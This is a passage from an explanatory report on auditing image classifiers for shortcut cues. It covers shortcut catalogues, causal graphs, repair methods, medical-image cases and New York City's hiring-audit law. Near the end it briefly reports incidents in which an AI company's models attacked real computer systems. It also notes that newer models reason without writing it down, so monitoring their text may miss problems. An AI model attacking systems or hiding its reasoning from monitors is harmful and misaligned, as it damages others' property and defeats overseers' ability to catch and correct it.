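The researchers had planted the shortcut in both text audits, but classifiers trained on ImageNet have shortcuts without anyone planting them. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) catalogued 322 of these in 233 of the dataset's 1,000 classes, and two later papers on graphs of vision transformers compare their findings with this catalogue.

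### A catalogue of shortcuts

Neuhaus and colleagues call a cue harmful only if it can trigger the class by itself. For example, classifiers label photographs of bird feeders "hummingbird" even when there is no bird in the picture.

To find such cues, they used an image classifier with 2,048 nodes in its last hidden layer. For each class, they applied principal component analysis to find groups of nodes whose contributions to the class logit rise and fall together across the training images. One component for "hummingbird" is high on images that show a feeder.

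A person then inspected ten components per class. For each component, they saw the five training images with the highest values and a picture that an algorithm had generated from plain grey to maximize the component's value. If the generated picture showed a feeder and no bird, the component was probably a harmful shortcut. The inspection took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet, and a second person checked the results.

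For 100 of the cues, they also collected 75 photographs per cue that show it without the class object. Their test compares these with ordinary test photographs of the class. The score (AUC) is the chance that a random photograph of the class gets a higher class probability than a random photograph of the cue alone. A classifier that ignored the cue should score close to 1.

A high AUC does not guarantee correct labels. If every freight car gets a probability of 0.99 and every graffiti-covered wall gets 0.90, the AUC is 1, although the classifier labels every wall a freight car. Neuhaus and colleagues also kept only photographs that at least two of four classifiers had mislabelled, so the score measures how a classifier performs on known bad cases rather than on a fair sample of graffiti.

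### The freight-car graph

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* took seven classes from the catalogue and built a graph for one photograph of each. The nodes of each graph are learned features in the residual stream. The method picks the three last-layer features with the largest estimated effect on the class logit, then the three features in the layer below with the strongest edges to those three, and so on down to the first layer.

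In the graph for "freight car", three features feed into a last-layer feature that responds to freight cars. One responds to graffiti, one to containers and one to wheels, all in the layer below. An auditor unaware of the graffiti shortcut could probably spot it here, since graffiti is the only one of the three that is not part of a freight car. A heat map could not separate the graffiti from the side of the car.

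The graph also shows where to intervene. Ablating the freight-car feature would remove the evidence from containers and wheels along with the graffiti, but one layer earlier the three are still separate.

The researchers ablated one feature per class, all in that layer. Besides graffiti, they chose features for bird feeders (hummingbird), eucalyptus (koala), water jets (fireboat), labels (hard disc), houses or a river (gondola), and tennis courts or players (racket).

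| Classifier | ImageNet accuracy | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.849 | 0.854 |
| One feature ablated per class | 0.848 | 0.904 |
| SpuFix | 0.848 | 0.917 |

SpuFix is the repair that Neuhaus and colleagues proposed. It subtracts the contribution of each spurious component from the class logit whenever that contribution is positive:

new logit = old logit − sum of max(contribution, 0).

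The correction subtracts only positive contributions, so if graffiti adds 3 to a freight-car logit of 9, the new logit is 6, but if its contribution is −1, the logit stays at 9. SpuFix finds its components from all the training images of a class, while each graph came from a single photograph. The single-feature ablations still achieved about four-fifths of SpuFix's improvement in AUC, which suggests that a feature found in one photograph of a graffiti-covered freight car also matters in others. A better repair could score higher than SpuFix, which the paper calls an "upper bound", since the maximum AUC is 1.

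The overall accuracy figures give very little information about the seven classes. ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs per class, so these classes make up 350 of its 50,000 photographs. A drop of 0.1 percentage points in overall accuracy means that the network classifies about 50 fewer photographs correctly. If all of those were in the seven classes, accuracy there would have fallen by about 14 points. An auditor would need the accuracy for each class, and especially for freight cars without graffiti.

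The researchers also knew which shortcuts to look for. They chose classes with documented shortcuts, used a photograph that contained the cue, and picked the matching feature by hand. The trial is good evidence that a known shortcut can appear in a small, readable graph and that ablating it helps, but it gives neither a detection rate for unknown shortcuts nor a false-alarm rate. The researchers also left out "flagpole" and "bookshop", two classes that Neuhaus and colleagues found to be strongly affected by shortcuts even in models trained on more data.

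The older catalogue is a strong alternative to the graph for finding shortcuts. It already included the graffiti, and it covered every class without needing an autoencoder. Once the autoencoders exist, though, the graph needs only one photograph and a few seconds of computing, and it shows which other features the shortcut combines with. An auditor investigating one strange prediction may find the graph more useful than a search of the whole dataset.

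### A rule for flagging shortcuts automatically

Chen and colleagues try to find shortcuts without a person inspecting each class. They start with the feature that most influences the class logit and call it the target. For every earlier feature, they then measure how strongly it connects to the target and how often the two are active in the same photograph of the class.

| Connection to the target | Often active together | Rarely active together |
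|---|---|---|
| Strong | Genuine cause | Shortcut |
| Weak | Probably shared with other classes | Not flagged |

The reasoning is that a strong connection means the model uses the feature, but a feature that rarely appears with the class cannot be essential to it. The photographs come from ImageNet, LVIS and Visual Genome.

The rule flagged graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird", and the catalogue lists both. The feeder suits the rule well, because Neuhaus and colleagues found a whole feeder in only about 15% of the hummingbird training images and part of one in another 15%. But these two classes are only examples, so we can't tell from them how often the rule misses a feature or raises a false alarm.

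"Bird feeder" may also be too narrow a name. When Neuhaus and colleagues searched nine million photographs for the hummingbird cue, many of the results showed red flowers. Hummingbird feeders have parts that imitate flowers, so the classifier may be responding to something the two share. If so, an auditor who tested only feeders would underestimate how often the shortcut misleads the classifier.

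### Where the rule fails

The rule has a blind spot for cues that appear in nearly every training image. Suppose an auditor applies it to a wolf classifier and finds four features with strong connections to the target:

| Feature | Wolf photographs in which it is active | Rule's verdict | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 95% | Genuine cause | Genuine cause |
| Snow | 98% | Genuine cause | Shortcut |
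| Photographer's signature | 10% | Shortcut | Shortcut |
| Bared teeth | 10% | Shortcut | Genuine cause |

The rule cannot distinguish snow from fur, because both have a strong connection and a high rate of co-occurrence. It also wrongly flags bared teeth, which are part of a wolf but rarely visible. Missing the snow shortcut is the more serious error, because training strongly reinforces a cue that is almost always present. If the rule used only the training images from Waterbirds, it would also classify water as a genuine cause.

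Chen and colleagues partly anticipate this. They define a spurious feature as one that rarely occurs with the class in an "unbiased environment", and they combine three collections to avoid relying on the bias of any one. This helps only if the collections have different biases. Even then, the combined rate can hide the difference. Suppose snow is active in 98% of 1,000 wolf photographs from ImageNet and in 40% of 1,000 from elsewhere. The combined rate is 69%, which may still count as high. An auditor should compare the rates between collections before merging them, because a fall from 98% to 40% is a much clearer warning than an average of 69%.

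Even that comparison fails when the correlation exists in nature, as it does between waterbirds and water. To break the correlation, the auditor has to change the background while keeping the animal, for example by using composite images like those in Waterbirds.

There is a further problem with the connection strengths. The rule looks for features that rarely occur with the class, but the co-activation weighting described earlier tends to make the connections of such features look weak. (The rule and the weighting use different sets of images, so the conflict is not exact.)

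Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their class-level graphs do not fully capture causal relations, so a flagged feature is only a candidate, like the cues UNMASK proposes for text.

### Birds and backgrounds

Chen and colleagues also used graphs to remove a known shortcut, the background in Waterbirds. Their classifier was a single linear layer on top of CLIP, whose own weights stayed fixed. They built one graph from training images with water backgrounds and another from training images with land backgrounds. Assuming that features for recognising birds would appear in both, they ablated every feature that appeared in only one. If W and L are the two sets of features, the ablated set is

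(W ∪ L) \ (W ∩ L).

For example, if the water graph contained wings, beaks and waves, and the land graph contained wings, beaks and bamboo, they would ablate waves and bamboo by setting each to its mean.

| Method | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| Graphs of transcoder features | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Same method with a standard autoencoder | 0.99 | 0.53 |
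| Same method with a newer autoencoder | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| SpLiCE | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Random active features | 1.00 | 0.22 |

SpLiCE, the best competing method, works only on the model's last layer, where a person removes named concepts related to land, such as "bamboo" and "forest". The graph method was 11 points more accurate than SpLiCE on waterbirds on land. As a control, Chen and colleagues ablated the same number of features, chosen at random from the highly active ones, and accuracy on that group fell by more than half. The improvement therefore depends on which features they ablated, not just how many.

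They describe the selection as automatic, and nobody had to choose features by hand. But somebody had to sort the images by background, which requires knowing that the background is the cue. The experiment therefore tests only whether graphs can help repair a shortcut that someone has already found.

Sorting the images by background also nearly sorts them by bird. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) reports that 1,057 of the 1,241 training images with water backgrounds show waterbirds (85%), and 3,498 of the 3,554 with land backgrounds show landbirds (98%). If the graphs used the images in these proportions, a feature for webbed feet could appear only in the water graph, and the method would ablate it along with the features for waves. A safer comparison would use only waterbirds, some on water and some on land, although the training set has just 56 images of waterbirds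 on land.

Another weakness is that Chen and colleagues report results for only two of the four groups, both on land. A classifier that simply answered "waterbird" more often would improve on waterbirds on land and get worse on landbirds on land, which matches their result. For a rough estimate of this effect, suppose the classifier's scores for each group follow a bell curve of the same width. Moving the cut-off until accuracy on landbirds on land falls from 0.98 to 0.95 would raise accuracy on waterbirds on land from 0.48 to about 0.64, with no change in how the classifier treats backgrounds.

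The ablation reached 0.71, so on this assumption a shifted cut-off could explain most of the gain, but not all of it. The standard autoencoder gained only five points on waterbirds on land, but it also gained one point on landbirds on land, which such a shift cannot explain.

Results for landbirds on water would help distinguish the two explanations, because accuracy on that group should rise if the ablation removed the reliance on backgrounds and fall if it only made "waterbird" a more likely answer. Without results for that group and for waterbirds on water, 0.71 is only an upper bound on the worst-group accuracy.

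### Repairs that use no graph

Kumar reports results for all four groups using a much simpler method, which blurs every training image and records whether a trained classifier's predicted label changes. The idea is that the classifier handles most images with a shared rule, such as "water means waterbird", and memorises the exceptions one by one. Blurring keeps the broad colours of a background but destroys the fine detail that a memorised answer depends on.

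The blur changed the label for about 70% of the birds on mismatched backgrounds, compared with 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Kumar then retrained the classifier from the same starting point, and within each class he drew equally often from the images whose labels had changed and from the others. For comparison, he did the same with the true groups.

| Group | Original | Retrained using blur | Retrained using true groups |
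|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 99.7% | 97.8% | 96.8% |
| Landbirds on water | 77.8% | 81.0% | 89.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 57.3% | 80.8% | 85.8% |
| Waterbirds on water | 93.6% | 93.5% | 91.9% |

Both groups with mismatched backgrounds improved, so predicting "waterbird" more often cannot explain the result. But the result comes from a single training run on one dataset, and Kumar did not test other amounts of blur.

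*SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) achieves a still higher worst-group accuracy of 89.5% without group labels. The method clusters each class's images by appearance and adapts an image generator to produce more images like those in the small clusters. It trains a classifier on the real and generated images together, then retrains the classifier's last layer on a balanced set of generated images.

These figures are well above the 71% from the graph method, but the comparison is unfair. Chen and colleagues started from a fixed CLIP model that got 48% of waterbirds on land right, while Kumar started from a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, that got 57.3% right. Their gains on that group were almost identical, at 23 and 23.5 points. Kumar also retrained the classifier, as did Luo and colleagues. Retraining can teach a network to use the bird's body more, while ablation can only remove features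 the network already has.

The room for improvement may also differ. With the true groups, Kumar's classifier reached 85.8%, so the blur method achieved about 82% of the available improvement. Chen and colleagues don't give a comparable upper limit for CLIP. A fair test would apply every method to the same CLIP model, report results for all four groups, and use a linear layer trained on balanced groups as the upper limit.

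An auditor also wants to know what the classifier relied on, and these repairs don't reveal the cue. SAGE could fix a shortcut without anyone identifying it, which may be enough for a developer but gives an auditor nothing to report. The blur method at least produces a list of images to inspect. It flagged 462 images, of which 169 (37%) had mismatched backgrounds, compared with 5% of the whole training set. Someone looking through the flagged images might well notice the backgrounds, and could then swap them to test whether the classifier relies on them.

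### Medical images

Hospital markings and scanner differences are among the most worrying shortcuts, as the pneumonia classifier that recognised hospitals showed. No published study seems to have exposed such a shortcut yet with a full graph of a medical classifier's internals. The closest examples examine single attention heads, single features or lists of named concepts.

*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026) examined all 144 attention heads of a vision transformer on chest X-rays. One head concentrated on a single patch far more than any other head did. On an X-ray with text in the top left corner, it placed 34.6% of its attention on one patch of that text. In 123 of 200 X-rays, it attended more than twice as strongly to the corner as to the centre of the image, where the lungs are.

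They then used software to paint over the corner with plausible tissue. In those 123 images, the head's attention to the lungs rose by about half on average, while in the other 77 it hardly changed. This is reasonable evidence that something in the corner draws the head's attention.

The evidence that a classifier relies on the text is much weaker. Muhumuza and Kalenzi ablated the head in a version of the model trained to diagnose chest conditions. The diagnosis changed for 4.9% of the images where the head had favoured the corner and for 5.2% of the others. When they ablated three suspicious heads together, the diagnosis changed for 9.8% of the first group and 11.7% of the second. They conclude that other components carry the same information, and that auditing the internals "finds what behavioural testing cannot".

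Such redundancy is possible, but the classifier may instead make little use of the text. If the cue is redundant, painting over the text should change the diagnosis, because that removes the cue from every component at once. Muhumuza and Kalenzi had the edited images but report only their effect on attention. Until someone measures the effect on diagnoses, the head is only evidence of a possible shortcut. The head was already present when the model had been trained only on ImageNet, before any X-rays, so it is probably a general detector of contrast in corners.

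A controlled experiment on skin-cancer classifiers shows that a network can represent a marking without using it. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, added an artificial microscope mark to some photographs of melanoma. They trained one classifier on these photographs and another on photographs without the mark. When they gave both classifiers marked images, they could detect the mark in the early layers of each. The classifier trained without the mark filtered it out a few layers before the output, while the other kept it all the way through.

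Standard probes still attributed up to 12% of the total importance to the mark in the clean classifier, because the mark correlated with melanoma in the audit images. ICON, which divides the variation in each layer among a list of concepts and the diagnosis, attributed less than 1% to the mark in the last two layers. ICON doesn't produce a graph, and the auditor has to supply the list of concepts. However, it also measures how much of the variation none of them explains, and a large unexplained share can be a sign that the list is incomplete.

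*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) makes the same distinction for scanners and hospitals, arguing that being able to identify them from a model's activations is not evidence that the model relies on them. It adds that a hospital may correlate with how ill its patients are, so removing everything related to the hospital could remove medically useful information too.

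Whether a feature is a shortcut can also be less clear in medicine than with graffiti. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) found that "wiring" was one of the top concepts behind how a model classified chest X-rays as normal or abnormal. The concept responded to pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads. The paper calls this an obvious shortcut, because the wires show that a doctor already suspected illness. That is right if the task is to find disease in the tissue, but a pacemaker is arguably relevant if "abnormal" includes any sign of heart trouble.

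*EXPOSE* (Witte, Lennartz and colleagues, 2026) has the most useful data for building a graph. The researchers scanned 8,141 prostate tissue samples on two different scanners, so each pair of images shows the same tissue. They trained an autoencoder on a pathology model's activations, and a linear classifier to identify the scanner from the autoencoder's features. After they masked the features that best identified the scanner, a new classifier for predicting cancer recurrence worked better on images from other scanning and preparation conditions.

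This treats each feature separately and does not trace how scanner information reaches the prediction. But path patching needs pairs like these. An auditor could run an existing relapse classifier on one scan of a sample and patch in activations from the other. Because the tissue is the same, any change in the prediction would come from the scanner.

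## What a positive or negative result allows an auditor to say

People who commission an audit usually want to know whether the classifier relies on something it shouldn't. A causal graph shows only which nodes changed the output when ablated, on which examples, and with which kind of ablation. How much more an auditor can conclude depends on what they found and on whether editing the input gave the same result.

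### Removing a node changes the output

Suppose the auditor of the wolf classifier finds a node that is active on snow whether or not there is an animal in the picture. On 400 photographs of huskies in snow, ablating it lowers the "wolf" logit by 1.2 on average. The node therefore contributes to the output on photographs like these. That is not yet reliance on snow, because the node may also respond to other pale things. So the auditor replaces the snow with grass in the same photographs, and the logit falls by 1.9. A defensible finding would be:

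In 400 photographs of huskies in snow, replacing the snow with grass lowered the "wolf" logit by 1.9 on average. Ablating node 25, which responds to snow with or without an animal, lowered it by 1.2 (95% interval 1.1 to 1.3). The classifier relies on snow in these photographs, probably in part through this node.

The auditor should not write that the classifier "decides by snow", because the animal's ears may affect its decision more. The finding also does not show that snow is the only shortcut, or that deleting node 25 would remove the snow shortcut. In the film-review trial, deleting the selected heads left about a fifth of the shortcut's effect.

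The graph contributed to this finding by suggesting snow and showing a developer where to intervene. An auditor who already suspected snow could have skipped the graph.

The two tests can also disagree:

| Ablating the node | Editing the cue | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Output changes | Output changes | The classifier relies on the cue, probably in part through this node |
| Output changes | No change | The node matters, but its name is wrong or the edit left some of the cue in place |
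| No change | Output changes | The classifier relies on the cue, and other nodes can carry it |
| No change | No change | The classifier represents the cue, with no sign that it uses it |

An auditor is most likely to wrongly conclude that a classifier relies on a shortcut when ablating a node changes the output but editing the snow in the image does not. If node 25 responds to white fur as well as snow, ablating it also removes evidence about the animal. Calling it the "snow node" then makes a relevant feature look like a shortcut.

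### Removing a node changes nothing

Networks represent many things they don't use. The skin-cancer classifier, for example, detected a microscope mark and then filtered it out. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary notes, similarly reports that two features in a language model can both be active on a prompt while only one of them causes the output. It also reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the model help predict whether changing the feature will change the model's behaviour.

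"No change" needs a number, because a small sample can hide a real effect. Suppose a node in a pneumonia classifier responds to hospital tags, and the auditor has decided that an average effect below 0.2 logits would not matter. Ablating the node changes the logit by −0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. On 25 X-rays, the 95% interval runs from about −0.43 to 0.39, so an effect of 0.2 is still possible. On 1,000 X-rays it runs from −0.08 to 0.04, which rules out an effect that large. The auditor could then write:

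Node 112 responds to hospital tags. On 1,000 tagged X-rays, ablating the node changed the pneumonia logit by −0.02 on average (95% interval −0.08 to 0.04). Painting over the tag changed the logit by 0.01 on average (−0.05 to 0.07). Any average effect of the tag on the logit for these X-rays is probably smaller than 0.2.

Without the painted X-rays, the last sentence could only be about node 112, because another node might do the same job.

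### The graph shows nothing suspicious

A graph that shows no shortcut is the weakest finding because it has many possible explanations. The classifier may have no shortcuts, or the graph may have missed one because the cue never appeared in the examples, was too rare to pass the threshold, acted through an autoencoder's error, or was carried by several nodes that compensated for one another. The right node may also be in the graph under a label that makes it seem harmless.

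How reassuring the result is depends on how often the method finds shortcuts that exist. Suppose that half of all classifiers of some kind have a serious shortcut, and that auditors raise a false alarm on 10% of the others. The chance that a particular classifier has a shortcut is then 50% before the audit, and afterwards it is:

| Share of shortcuts the method finds | After a warning | After a clean result |
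|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 10% |
| 70% | 88% | 25% |
| 30% | 75% | 44% |

With a detection rate of 30%, a clean result hardly changes the odds that there is a problem, but a warning is still worth taking seriously. The auditor can also check a warning by editing the input, which isn't possible with a clean result because it doesn't identify anything to edit.

Since nobody seems to have measured this rate for causal graphs, the auditor doesn't know which row applies. The finding has to include that:

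A graph built from 2,000 training photographs preserved 82% of the "wolf" logit on new photographs. Two readers examined all 60 nodes and judged none of them irrelevant to the animal. The method's detection rate is unknown, and the result provides no evidence about cues that were absent from those photographs.

A client will want to shorten this to "no shortcuts found". The auditor should refuse, because most people will read that as "no shortcuts".

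### When people don't know what to look for

The best evidence about unknown shortcuts comes from tests of older explanation methods. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, 2022) trained image classifiers with planted shortcuts and tested whether explanations would reveal them to someone who had not been told about them. The classifiers estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays and recognised ten breeds of dog. The shortcuts were a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes and a blurred background, each added only to images of one class.

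To confirm that a classifier relied on the cue, they added the cue to images that the classifier had not assigned to the associated class, then measured the share it now assigned to that class. They called a model spurious if this share was above 85%, and normal if it was below 10% for all cues and classes. Because this check edits the inputs, they knew which models relied on the cue before they looked at any explanation.

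They tested four kinds of saliency map by measuring how closely each map resembled an ideal one that highlighted only the cue. A score of 1 means an exact match, and they treat scores above 0.75 as high. These are the results for images with the hospital tag, for two of the four kinds of map:

| Dataset | Gradient, spurious model | Gradient, normal model | Guided backpropagation, spurious model | Guided backpropagation, normal model |
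|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Dogs | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag whether or not the model relied on it. For dogs, the gradient maps suggested reliance on the tag slightly more strongly for the normal model than for the spurious one, so an auditor could have learned very little from a bright tag on such a map. For the blurred background, all four kinds of map scored only 0.13 to 0.35 on spurious models, so they mostly failed to highlight the cue even on images that contained it.

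Adebayo and colleagues also simulated an auditor who has only images without the cue. They compared the spurious model's maps with the normal model's on such images, where high similarity would mean that the spurious model's maps look normal. They conclude that an auditor could not have detected the tag from the maps, but three of the four kinds of map had similarities of only 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak or close to weak on their own scale. These scores don't establish the conclusion, though it may still be right, because a real auditor has no normal model to compare with, and two normal models might differ as much.

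The other two methods depended even more directly on what the user already suspected. TCAV measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when the user tested for them, with fewer false alarms than the maps. When the user tested only ordinary medical concepts, such as the wrist, the results for spurious and normal models looked alike. The second method ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. It can reveal a hospital tag, but only if the user starts with a test image that has one and notices that the top-ranked training images have one too.

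A method that finds concepts automatically did not solve this. It cuts images into segments and tests each as a possible concept, but it isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples tried and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

Finally, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, judged dog classifiers with the help of SmoothGrad (a smoothed saliency map), TCAV, training-image rankings or no explanation. Some had been told about possible spurious cues and some had not. They rated how likely they were to recommend each model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). These are the median ratings:

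| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Spurious model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

No explanation led people to clearly reject the spurious model if they had not been told about the spurious cue, and only TCAV did if they had. Adebayo and colleagues call the methods ineffective when the cue is unknown. That seems a little harsh, because SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the median rating of the spurious model from 4 to 3 without lowering that of the normal one. But a 3 is noncommittal, and a hospital might well go ahead with a model that its auditor rated that way.

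### What carries over to causal graphs

The study did not test causal graphs, so its numbers don't apply to them. Some of the reasons for the failures do.

A negative result depends on the images used to build the graph. If none of them has a hospital tag, a node that responds only to tags is inactive on all of them, so ablating it changes nothing and it stays out of the graph. Training images would usually include tags, but an auditor who gets a separate set of test images without tags from the developer could miss the cue.

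An auditor who reads sixty nodes also has to notice that something is odd, just as people in the study had to. A tag is easy to name, but a node that responds to blurred backgrounds might get a name like "soft focus" or "close-up", and the auditor might pass over it.

Graphs should produce fewer false alarms, because ablating a tag node should barely change the logit if the classifier ignores the tag. They also avoid TCAV's main weakness, which was that it needed a list of concepts in advance. These are good reasons to expect an improvement, but nobody knows how large it would be.

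### A trial that would measure it

A proper trial would borrow most of its design from Adebayo and colleagues. The organisers might train 40 classifiers, plant a shortcut in 20 of them and check all 40 by editing inputs. The cues should vary, because a method that finds a hospital tag in every image of a class may still miss a blur, a writing style or a name that appears in 0.3% of reviews. The trial needs classifiers without a planted cue because an auditor who calls every model suspicious would otherwise get a perfect score.

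The auditors must not know which classifiers have a shortcut or what the cues are. Existing trials of graphs don't meet this condition, because the researchers who read the gender features and the graffiti graph knew what they were looking for. Before starting, the organisers should define a detection so that "the model uses snow" counts and "Node 25 looks odd" does not.

Other auditors should get the same classifiers and the same number of hours, but no graph. Some could use saliency maps, and others only the training data and tools for editing inputs. If they find as many shortcuts as the auditors who had the graph, the graph has added nothing to the search, however faithfully it represents the classifier.

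A trial with forty classifiers would still produce only rough estimates. If the auditors found 14 of the 20 shortcuts, the detection rate would be 70%, with a 95% interval of about 48% to 85%. If they raised no false alarms on the other 20 classifiers, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 14%. Planted cues also tend to be stronger and tidier than natural ones, so the trial would probably overestimate how often auditors detect natural shortcuts. Even so, it would give auditors an estimate of the detection rate, which is currently unknown.

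### GRAFT as a partial example

*GRAFT* (Sahoo and Mishra, May 2026) ran part of such a trial on a different kind of classifier, a graph neural network. This kind of network takes a graph as its input, such as a set of research papers joined by citations, with a list of words for each paper. Here "graph" means the data, not an explanation of the network. GRAFT ranks the input attributes, such as words, that matter most to each class. It picks ten varied examples of the class, scores every attribute with integrated gradients and averages the sizes of the scores. It does not map the network's internal parts or their connections, so it does not produce a causal explanatory graph.

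Researchers tested GRAFT by adding an artificial attribute to the data, present in 95% of the items in one class and 5% of the others, and training a new network each time. Across 11 combinations of dataset and network type, GRAFT ranked the planted attribute first nine times, second once and third once.

That is a strong result for a known cue, but it falls well short of the trial above. All 11 networks had a planted attribute, so they can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate. Sahoo and Mishra knew which attribute they had planted, and counted a detection when it appeared among the top 20 for its class. An auditor who didn't know the attribute would have to pick it out of the list. In four cases it also appeared in the lists for every other class, which Sahoo and Mishra attribute to the network relying on it more widely.

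The paper also presents the experiment as a way to distinguish attributes the network uses from those that are only correlated with the label. It can't quite do that, because the planted attribute was presumably both used by the network and correlated with the label. Counting how often each attribute occurs in each class would probably have ranked it near the top too. A harder test would include a second attribute that is just as strongly correlated with the label but that the network ignores, and check that GRAFT ranks it low.

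### Use is not the same as wrongness

A graph can show that a classifier uses a cue, but deciding whether it should requires a judgement about the task. Adebayo and colleagues likewise leave it to a subject expert to decide whether a signal is spurious.

Graffiti on a freight car is an easy case. For a harder one, suppose an audit finds that a classifier that screens job applications marks people down for career gaps. A gap may be relevant if the job depends on recent technical knowledge, but the same node may also stand in for sex, because in many places women take time off to care for children more often than men do.

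Suppose that 10% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants have a gap, and that the tool selects 50% of people without a gap and 20% of people with one. Then it selects

- 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 20% = 47% of the men, and
- 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 20% = 41% of the women.

The tool never uses an applicant's sex, and a correct graph would contain no node for it. Yet women are less likely to get through. An auditor who reported only that "the classifier does not use sex" would be telling the truth and leaving out what most applicants would want to know. A better sentence would be:

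> The tool lowers the scores of applicants with career gaps. In this sample, women had gaps three times as often as men, and the tool selected 41% of women and 47% of men. It is up to the employer to show that a gap is relevant to this job.

### Audits of outcomes

Bias-audit rules, by contrast, generally require outcomes by group. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers to screen candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for disparate impact within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection wrote the detailed rule, which took effect in July 2023 according to the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*.

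For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates the share selected in each category of sex, race or ethnicity, and each combination of these. The impact ratio is

selection rate for a category / selection rate for the most selected category.

For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the shares of each category that score above the median. In the career-gap example, the ratio for women is 41/47, or about 0.87. The law requires employers to publish the ratios but sets no minimum.

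The rule's worked example shows how unstable a ratio can be when a category is small. The tool selects 555 of 1,181 women and 667 of 1,390 men, which gives women a ratio of 0.979. The lowest ratio is 0.789, for Native American women, but there were only 17 of them, of whom the tool selected seven. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The rule lets an auditor leave out categories with less than 2% of the data, including this one.

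None of this requires looking inside the model, and a causal graph can't replace it, because a graph can't show how many women a tool selects. The impact ratio doesn't show why a tool selects fewer women, and it can miss a use of sex that leaves outcomes equal. If the developer of the career-gap tool added a bonus for women that raised their selection rate to 47%, the impact ratio would be 1.00 even though the tool now used sex directly. A causal graph should show that use.

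An auditor might use the ratio to find a disparity and a graph to look for its source. Ablating the career-gap node and recalculating the ratio would show how much of the disparity depends on that node. The law requires the outcome tests but doesn't prevent an auditor from doing more.

A graph relates more directly to the law's notice requirement. At least ten business days before using a tool, an employer must tell candidates in the city which "job qualifications and characteristics" the tool will use. If an employer listed only skills and experience, but the tool also relied on the name of an applicant's sports club, the notice would be incomplete. A graph might reveal that reliance, and rerunning the tool on an application with the club name edited could confirm it.

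New York City's AI hiring law may not have led to much scrutiny of any kind. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", citing its handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews.

### Access and the choice of examples

An auditor needs a network's weights to build a graph of its internals, or at least a way to change its activations and read the results. Auditing outcomes requires only a table of applicants and decisions. In the City of New York's worked example, a vendor provides past selection data from several employers. An auditor who has access to the model's outputs but not its weights can still test a suspected cue by editing applications.

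If the developer grants access, the auditor should record which version of the model they examined. They should also choose the examples themselves or say who did, because the graph will omit any cue that doesn't appear in the examples.

Explanations can also be manipulated deliberately, so an auditor should not rely on a graph that the developer built and nobody else can reproduce.

### What laboratories are doing now

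The leading AI companies have become less interested in complete maps of a model's mechanisms. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes choosing practical problems and measuring progress on them directly.

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026) that the team had mainly focused on decomposing models into interpretable components and describing how these interact, a goal close to the ideal behind a causal graph. The team now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so monitoring only their text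 may miss problems. Another is that the company needs to investigate incidents, including some in which its models attacked real computer systems.

These decisions concern large language models, which are much harder to map completely than a classifier of birds or job applications, so they don't show that graphs fail as audits. If anything, the investigations that Lindsey describes suit such tools better than an open-ended search does, because the investigator starts with a known behaviour and looks for its cause. An auditor with one strange prediction to explain is in the same position, and can check each suspected cause by changing it.
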